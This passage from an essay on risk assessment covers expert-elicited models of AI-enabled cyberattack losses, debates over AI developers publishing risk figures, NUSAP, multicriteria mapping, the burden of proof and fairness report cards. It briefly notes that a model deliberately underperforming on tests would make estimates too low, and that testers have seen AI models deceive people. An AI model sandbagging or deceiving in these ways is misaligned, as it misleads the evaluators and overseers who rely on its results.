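B's estimates are only double A's at each step, but B's total is eight times as high (2 × 2 × 2). The final range of 6 to 48 shows that the experts disagree about the size of the danger, but a reader would need the estimates for each step to see that A and C disagree as well. A thinks attackers have the most trouble getting paid, and C thinks they have the most trouble getting in, so the two might spend a security budget quite differently.

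The range also gives little information about how likely its upper end is. Suppose each step's true probability is equally likely to be A's or B's. The chance of 48 incidents is then one in eight if the steps vary independently, but one in two if the same expert is right about every step. Murray and colleagues draw all the values in each run from the same expert partly to preserve such connections between steps.

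The range does not reflect errors that all the experts share. For example, if attackers could also bribe an employee and skip all three steps, and this worked in 1% of attempts, A's total would rise from 6 to about 16. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such models normally include an allowance for unlisted routes, and that they set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also do not model the likelihood that more criminals would try an attack once it became easier. They warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare losses are enormous.

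### What the cyber models found

The results are in a companion report by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine assessed only the ransomware attack on a small business, because one scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each person. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

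The AI available in late 2025 raised expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for phishing, in which amateurs use deceptive messages to steal from people. Expected losses fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

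Invented figures show how this can lower an average. If, without AI, nine in ten attacks cost $1 million and one in ten costs $50 million, the average loss is 0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $5.9 million. An estimator who expects AI to double the usual loss, but forgets the rare huge ones, might put every loss with AI at $2 million. The estimated average then falls by about two thirds, even though the estimator thinks AI makes a typical attack worse.

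In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

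Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them helps experts find out where they disagree. The comparison supports this, because it shows that studying the number of attackers and the cost of attacks would do more to narrow the gap than arguing about success rates. A single probability of catastrophe would not show which estimates to study.

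None of these models estimates the chance of a global catastrophe, or even the total risk from cyberattacks. The team thinks its method could extend to biological weapons and loss of control over AI. But loss of control has no baseline without AI, so those estimates would rely much more on expert judgment. The team also notes that if an AI model deliberately did badly on tests, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. Adding more scenarios would not correct this.

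### Should developers publish a number?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want AI developers to quantify far more than this. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, but it gives only their own views. They reviewed five developers' frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the frameworks stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or described a process for estimating probabilities.

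Collman and colleagues think a developer should estimate the total risk it creates, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They object that Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand the danger well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. They want a number, even if it is a guess, so that others can criticise it.

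STS writers usually make the opposite complaint. O'Donovan and colleagues object that collecting predictions through surveys hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in research. The Massachusetts waste figures and the Rasmussen study's headline risk, both older cases, support this worry because they reached the public with little sign of the doubts behind them. An AI company's guess of 1% could just as easily reach a newspaper or a parliament without its caveats.

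Both complaints can be right because they concern different omissions. A developer that releases a model without any estimate hides its judgement that the risk is low enough, while one that publishes only "1%" hides how little it knows. Publishing the 1% with the reasons for it, and saying which parts are guesses, would answer most of both complaints. Outsiders could then ask why the developer considers 1% acceptable.

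The disagreement is harder to resolve for dangers that nobody has thought of. Wynne would call this ignorance, and no evidence can settle whether a company should put the chance at 0.1% or 10%. Collman and colleagues would still ask for a figure. It would reveal almost nothing about the danger, but it would show what the company's leaders believe. If they privately put the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe at 10% and carry on, the public has good reason to want to know. STS scholars should want to know too, since they have spent decades asking experts to declare their assumptions.

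Both positions can also be misused. Collman and colleagues already believe that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest estimates to discourage investors. A company with the opposite interest could cite the STS critique as a reason to publish no estimate. The critique would support this only if the company also explained, in words, why it thinks the risk is low enough to continue.

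### What evidence a tiny risk requires

Around 2000, some people worried that a new particle collider in New York might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. The physicist Adrian Kent (2025), in *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, recalls criticising the safety assessments at the time. With a world population of six billion, showing only that the risk is below 1 in 50,000 does not rule out an expected loss of about 100,000 lives. Many colleagues resisted the elementary point that the acceptable probability of a disaster should be smaller when the possible loss is larger.

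Price's slogan for this principle is "big bang, low bar," meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. With eight billion people, a one in 10 million risk of extinction still means 800 expected deaths.

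Physicists had unusually good evidence that the collider was safe. *Extinction of the human species* explains that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, often collide at much higher energies without causing a catastrophe. By the 3 / T rule for failures too rare to test, it takes 30 million comparable trials without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 10 million. Physicists could find that many in nature, but they still had to argue that the natural collisions were similar enough to those in the collider.

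That argument could itself be mistaken, and for very small risks this possibility can matter more than the calculated risk. Let q be the chance that a safety argument is wrong:

total risk = (1 − q) × risk if the argument is right + q × risk if it is wrong

Suppose an argument implies a risk of 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 in 10,000. The total risk is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Having a second team check the argument independently may therefore be more useful than making the calculation more precise.

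AI has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because nobody can point to 30 million earlier cases of superhuman AI. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times Price's limit. Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm. This is the argument from inductive risk applied to a very large loss.

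One objection is that anyone could demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who promises an enormous reward for a small payment. Price answers that the problem does not apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those same probabilities unreliable, so this answer will not persuade anyone who agrees with them. Kent more carefully says that people need to be confident of a lower limit on the probability before they let the size of the loss sway them.

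The surveys cannot establish that lower limit. Better reasons to take the danger seriously are that many specialists can describe how it might arise, and that testers have already seen AI models deceive people, which is part of what those specialists describe. This is stronger support than Pascal's mugger can offer for his threat. It is enough to justify funding research and asking developers for evidence of safety before they go further. A lasting worldwide ban needs a stronger case because it would also deprive people of whatever medicines and other benefits advanced AI might have brought, and having enough evidence to investigate a danger does not settle how to weigh those losses.

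## Ways to assess risk that make judgement visible

Critics of risk assessment have also proposed their own procedures. Some of these procedures keep the usual calculation but require analysts to report how good each input is. Others let more people choose the questions, or change who has to prove that an activity is safe.

### Labelling a number with its history

The Massachusetts waste figures had lost their caveats by the time they became official statistics. In 1990 Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation that would record such caveats alongside the number. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the spread is the number's inexactness, the assessment is a judgement such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic", and the pedigree is a rating of how the number was produced.

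*Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, describes an early test that used the Dutch government's estimate of solvent vapour from paint. Officials calculated the total from sales figures, import statistics and guesses about how much thinner painters add. The assessment in this entry is invented, and the rest comes from the study.

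| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 52 |
| Unit | Thousand tonnes in 1998 |
| Spread | ±15%, which covers 95% of the simulated results |
| Assessment | Possibly low, because import statistics miss small shipments |
| Pedigree | Between 0.25 and 0.8 out of 1, depending on the input |

To get the pedigree, an expert scored each input from 0 to 4 on four criteria. An input's strength is its total score divided by 16, the maximum.

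| Input | Measures the right thing | Quality of data | Quality of method | Independent check | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 13/16 = 0.8 |
| Share of solvent in imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5/16 = 0.3 |

A weak input matters only if it has a large effect on the result, so the researchers plotted each input's strength against its contribution to the spread. The plot showed that the most serious problem was the share of solvent in imported paint, which "52 ± 15%" alone could not have shown. An agency that could afford one more study should therefore test some imported paint instead of refining the sales figures.

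The strength score can still hide a weakness. Sales figures for one group of customers scored 0 for independent checks, but their other high scores brought the overall strength to 0.7. The scores are also judgements. For a larger energy model, van der Sluijs and colleagues brought in 19 experts and showed the range of their scores instead of averaging them, so that readers could see where the experts disagreed.

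They also adapted the method to assess assumptions, which are closer to what STS scholars criticise. A Dutch estimate of deaths and hospital admissions caused by ozone depended on 24 assumptions. Experts rated the most important ones on questions such as whether other analysts would have assumed the same thing, and whether the analyst's own interests could have affected the choice. This can expose a doubtful assumption, but only if somebody recognises it as an assumption in the first place. In Massachusetts, NUSAP would have shown that the waste total came from managers' guesses, but not how much waste people were dumping illegally.

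### A wider circle of reviewers

NUSAP is part of Funtowicz and Ravetz's work on post-normal science. They argue that specialists in one field cannot check urgent and uncertain scientific advice by themselves, so they want an "extended peer community" that includes people who live with the problem or have to use the advice. Farmers in Cumbria, for example, could have reviewed the plan to fence in hill sheep before the scientists carried it out.

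These reviewers check the work and do not vote on the facts. The farmers knew enough about sheep to see that the trial would fail, but they could not settle how peat holds caesium by giving their opinion. Reviewers are most useful when they see the plan early, because farmers who comment on a finished report can only explain why the trial went wrong.

### Letting participants choose the criteria

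Multicriteria mapping addresses the complaint that assessors fix the options and the harms before anyone else can object. Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, tried it on genetically modified (GM) crops. Each participant works through four steps with an interviewer:

1. Review a basic set of options and add any others worth considering.
2. Choose the criteria for judging them.
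3. Score each option on each criterion twice, once on optimistic and once on pessimistic assumptions.
4. Give each criterion a weight.

An option's overall score is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights. Suppose two people agree on these invented scores out of 100:

| | Wildlife | Low food prices |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | 70–90 | 20–40 |
| GM | 30–70 | 60–90 |

A conservationist gives wildlife 80% of the weight, and a retailer gives it 30%. On pessimistic assumptions, the conservationist's score for organic farming is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. The full results are:

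| | Conservationist | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Organic | 60–80 | 35–55 |
| GM | 36–74 | 51–84 |

The two rank the options differently, although they agree on every score. But the options' ranges overlap, so even the conservationist has to accept that GM crops at their best (74) would score higher than organic farming at its worst (60).

The real study took place in 1998 and 1999, at the height of Britain's dispute over GM food. Twelve people from government, universities, industry and public interest groups compared ways of growing oilseed rape. They started with organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming and GM crops under three systems of control. They added 18 options of their own and used 117 criteria between them. No participant, including those from government and industry, thought official regulation covered all the criteria that mattered.

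Participants with a wide range of views scored organic farming above GM crops on environmental criteria. It also tended to do best overall, though with more disagreement. One industry participant scored it level with the GM options, and one opponent of GM crops accepted that some of them, at their best, could match some of the alternatives at their worst. Differences in weights explained some of the disagreement, but more of it came from which issues people included and how they thought the options should be judged, as one would expect from Wynne's account of framing.

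The success of organic farming is weaker evidence, because twelve selected people cannot represent the country and another twelve might have ranked the options differently. The sponsors and researchers also had interests in the subject. The food company Unilever paid for the study, and Mayer ran GeneWatch, a group concerned about genetic technology. The method assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, so participants who objected to GM crops on principle could express this only by ruling options out.

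Researchers have since used the method with much larger groups. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a study of obesity policy that involved more than 180 people in nine countries. A related method, deliberative mapping, adds ordinary citizens. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains that citizens and specialists rank the options in separate groups and meet during the process to discuss them. British researchers used deliberative mapping to compare ways of addressing a shortage of donor kidneys, and also ways of dealing with radioactive waste.

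### Alternating calculation and discussion

The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposed an "analytic-deliberative process". Officials, scientists and people affected by a decision first discuss what they need to know. Analysts then work on those questions, and the group uses the results to decide what to ask next.

Neighbours of the waterworks that stores chlorine might begin by asking about tanker deliveries during school hours, and engineers could estimate how much safer night deliveries would be. The neighbours might then ask whether the works needs chlorine at all, and the engineers would compare other disinfectants. Under the Red Book's separation of assessment from management, the engineers might have finished their report before anybody asked whether chlorine was needed. The process changes what the engineers calculate, but the agency still makes the decision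 and can ignore what it hears.

In 2003 Jasanoff proposed what she called "technologies of humility", by which she meant habits and institutions that make experts consider what their models leave out. She suggested four subjects to ask about, which for software that ranks job applicants might lead to these questions:

- **Framing:** does the employer want faster hiring or fairer hiring?
- **Vulnerability:** which applicants would a wrongful rejection hurt most, and why?
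- **Distribution:** who saves money, and who loses opportunities?
- **Learning:** how would the employer find out that it had rejected a good applicant?

The last question is especially useful because employers rarely see how rejected applicants perform elsewhere. But Jasanoff offers no rule for deciding when an answer is good enough. An employer could answer all four questions in a paragraph and change nothing, so somebody outside the company would need the power to reject a poor answer.

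### Advice with its conditions attached

Stirling's name for advice that gives several reasonable conclusions, each with its assumptions, is "plural and conditional".

The invented farming scores show how this could work. Taking the middle of each range, organic farming scores 80 for wildlife and 30 for prices, and GM scores 50 and 75. If w is the weight on wildlife, organic farming comes first when

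80w + 30(1 − w) > 50w + 75(1 − w), or w > 0.6

Advisers could then tell a minister that organic farming is better if wildlife deserves more than 60% of the weight, and that GM crops are better if it deserves less. This is more helpful than saying that experts disagree, because the minister learns which value judgement decides the matter.

A minister could still pick the conclusion that suits the government and present it as the scientific one, though anyone who read the advice could point out that it included others. Companies could also quote a minority view to delay regulation, much as the tobacco industry exploited scientific doubt. Advisers can make this harder by including only conclusions that fit the evidence and saying which popular conclusions do not.

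### Who has to prove what

Sunstein showed that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option. Treating precaution as a rule about the burden of proof avoids this problem. *The Precautionary Principle for Shift-Work Research and Decision-Making* lists four common elements of precaution: shifting this burden to the proponents of an activity, acting before the science is certain, exploring alternatives and involving the public.

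Suppose a regulator thinks a chemical should stay off the market if the probability that it is harmful exceeds 10%. The evidence is thin, and reasonable estimates run from 5% to 40%. With the same evidence and limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the probability is above 10%, it will fail, and the company can sell the chemical. If the company has to show that the probability is below 10%, the company will fail, and the chemical stays off the market.

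The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people collect. A company that can sell a product until somebody proves harm has little reason to pay for tests that might reveal it. If it has to prove safety first, it loses sales until it does the research. But it may then design the tests to favour its product, so a regulator would want independent laboratories to run them.

Nobody can prove that a product is perfectly safe, so the rule needs a standard such as the 10% limit. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* describes versions of the rule that require proponents to show an activity is "sufficiently" safe. It treats the burden of proof as a means to ends such as giving more weight to avoiding certain harms.

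The burden of proof need not always fall on people who want to act. Doctors usually need stronger evidence to give a treatment than to withhold it, because they have a duty to do no harm. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* argues that this reasoning may be less compelling for many public health decisions. For instance, a government that waits for proof before improving school ventilation during an epidemic also risks pupils' health.

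### Public panels for AI

AI developers mostly set their own limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to base these limits on public input, for instance through panels of different interested groups. Because many frameworks already recommend involving the public in planning, Ziosi and colleagues treat the lack of such involvement as a failure to apply accepted practice.

Developers have done little to take up the idea. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they examined documented a process for setting its risk tolerance. All except Google DeepMind scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and industry forums, neither of which is a public panel.

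In the nearest trial, people were asked how a model should behave, not how much danger they would accept. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on these rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and was about as capable. Developers can therefore use public input without making a model worse, but it is much harder to test whether a panel has chosen a good limit on catastrophic risk.

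A panel would also need a rule for combining its members' answers, and whoever chose the rule could change the resulting limit more than a thousandfold. Suppose three members say that the yearly chance of an AI disaster should be at most one in 10,000, one in a million and one in 100 million. Averaging their answers gives a limit of about one in 30,000, taking the middle answer gives one in a million, and letting any member insist on more safety gives one in 100 million.

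Nobody can yet measure whether a model meets such a limit. A panel might do better with questions closer to the decisions developers make, such as how much help with a weapon is too much, and whether to compare a new model with its competitors or with the tools available in 2021. Its members could discuss these questions without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.

### A report card for hiring tools

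Researchers have tested many hiring tools for bias, so there is more evidence about them than about catastrophic risk. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 21 measures of fairness and the studies that used them. Of 28 sets of results, 21 contained only single figures, with no estimate of how much they might vary.

They also found that only one of the 21 measures is a probability, and concluded that the others describe how severe the unfairness is but not how likely it is. This criticism is less serious, because a measure of unfairness doesn't have to be a probability. Researchers can calculate it for many job openings and report how often the result is bad, as Wilson and colleagues later did.

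They reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified applicants whose names suggested different races and sexes. Their measure was the selection rate of the less successful group divided by that of the more successful group. If the groups are the same size and a model picks 28 white men and 22 Black men, the ratio is 22/28, or 0.79. US employment practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. For one model, GritLM, they got these results for white and Black men:

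| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.763 | 0.759–0.768 |
| Cases below 0.8 | 55.4% | 54.1–56.7% |
| Cases below 0.666, a limit based on statistical significance | 20.7% | 19.7–21.8% |

The confidence intervals are narrow because the experiment was large. The choice of limit matters far more than sampling error. It changes the share of discriminatory cases by about 35 percentage points, and more data would not reduce that difference.

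Wilson and colleagues propose an AI Risk Report Card to present such results to people outside research. The card describes the activity and the possible harm, then rates the severity, the random variation and the strength of the knowledge behind the estimate, much as Aven recommends. It ends with an overall rating. In their example, they rate GritLM "very high risk", which they explain as moderate harm combined with high uncertainty.

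This card is better than a single fairness score, but it leaves out the most informative comparison. It gives the expected rate of harm as 54% to 57% of cases and mentions that experts disagree about what counts as harm, without adding that the figure falls to about 21% under the other limit. An employer who read only the card could not tell how much the disagreement matters. Adding the second figure would take one line. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the card is useful. Researchers could test this by giving the card to some recruiters and the usual scores to others.

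### Time, influence and results

All these methods take time. The GM crop study lasted 15 months and took about six months of full-time work, while AI developers often release new models within months of each other. A panel could not run a similar exercise for every release, but it could set limits in advance and review them each year. Some decisions cannot wait even for a short consultation. After Chernobyl, for example, the British government could not hold months of discussions before restricting sheep sales.

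Organised groups can also dominate a process that is open to everyone, because they can pay people to attend. Choosing citizens at random, as courts choose jurors, makes this harder. But whoever runs the panel still chooses the question and the experts who brief its members. An AI company that asked citizens how to release a model safely, for instance, would exclude the question of whether to release it.

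Participation may also have little effect on the decision. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on GM crops. GMWatch's *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* reprints a 2004 article in which Stirling and Mayer say the debate revealed serious concerns about the purpose of the crops and how regulators assessed them. In March 2004 the government nevertheless approved GM maize in principle, after field trials of the crop had found benefits. It opposed growing the tested GM beet and oilseed rape because their trials had found harm to wildlife.

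The national debate therefore seems to have had less effect than the field trials. But the trials reflected pressure for a wider assessment that covered how farmers changed their use of weedkiller as well as the crop itself. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared GM crops with conventionally bred crops that also tolerate weedkiller. That would have isolated the effect of genetic modification, while the government's comparison showed what might happen to wildlife if farmers switched to GM crops from the crops they already grew. The critics who pressed for the wider assessment had helped to change the decision on two of the three crops.

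Some broader evidence suggests that participation improves decisions. In 2002 the policy researcher Thomas Beierle reviewed 239 published cases of public involvement in US environmental decisions. Most contained evidence that participants had improved the decision, often by adding information or ideas. A 2008 National Research Council report also concluded that public participation, when agencies do it well, improves decisions and makes people more likely to accept them.

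These findings are encouraging, but people may be more likely to write about successful cases, and researchers usually cannot tell what an agency would have decided without the public. The qualifier "when agencies do it well" also makes it possible to blame any failure on poor execution. There is even less evidence for the other methods. Dutch officials included NUSAP in their guidance on uncertainty, which shows that an agency found it usable but not that it improved the agency's decisions. Researchers could at least check whether inputs with low pedigree scores later needed larger corrections than inputs with high scores. If they did not, the scores would be a poor guide to which numbers to distrust.
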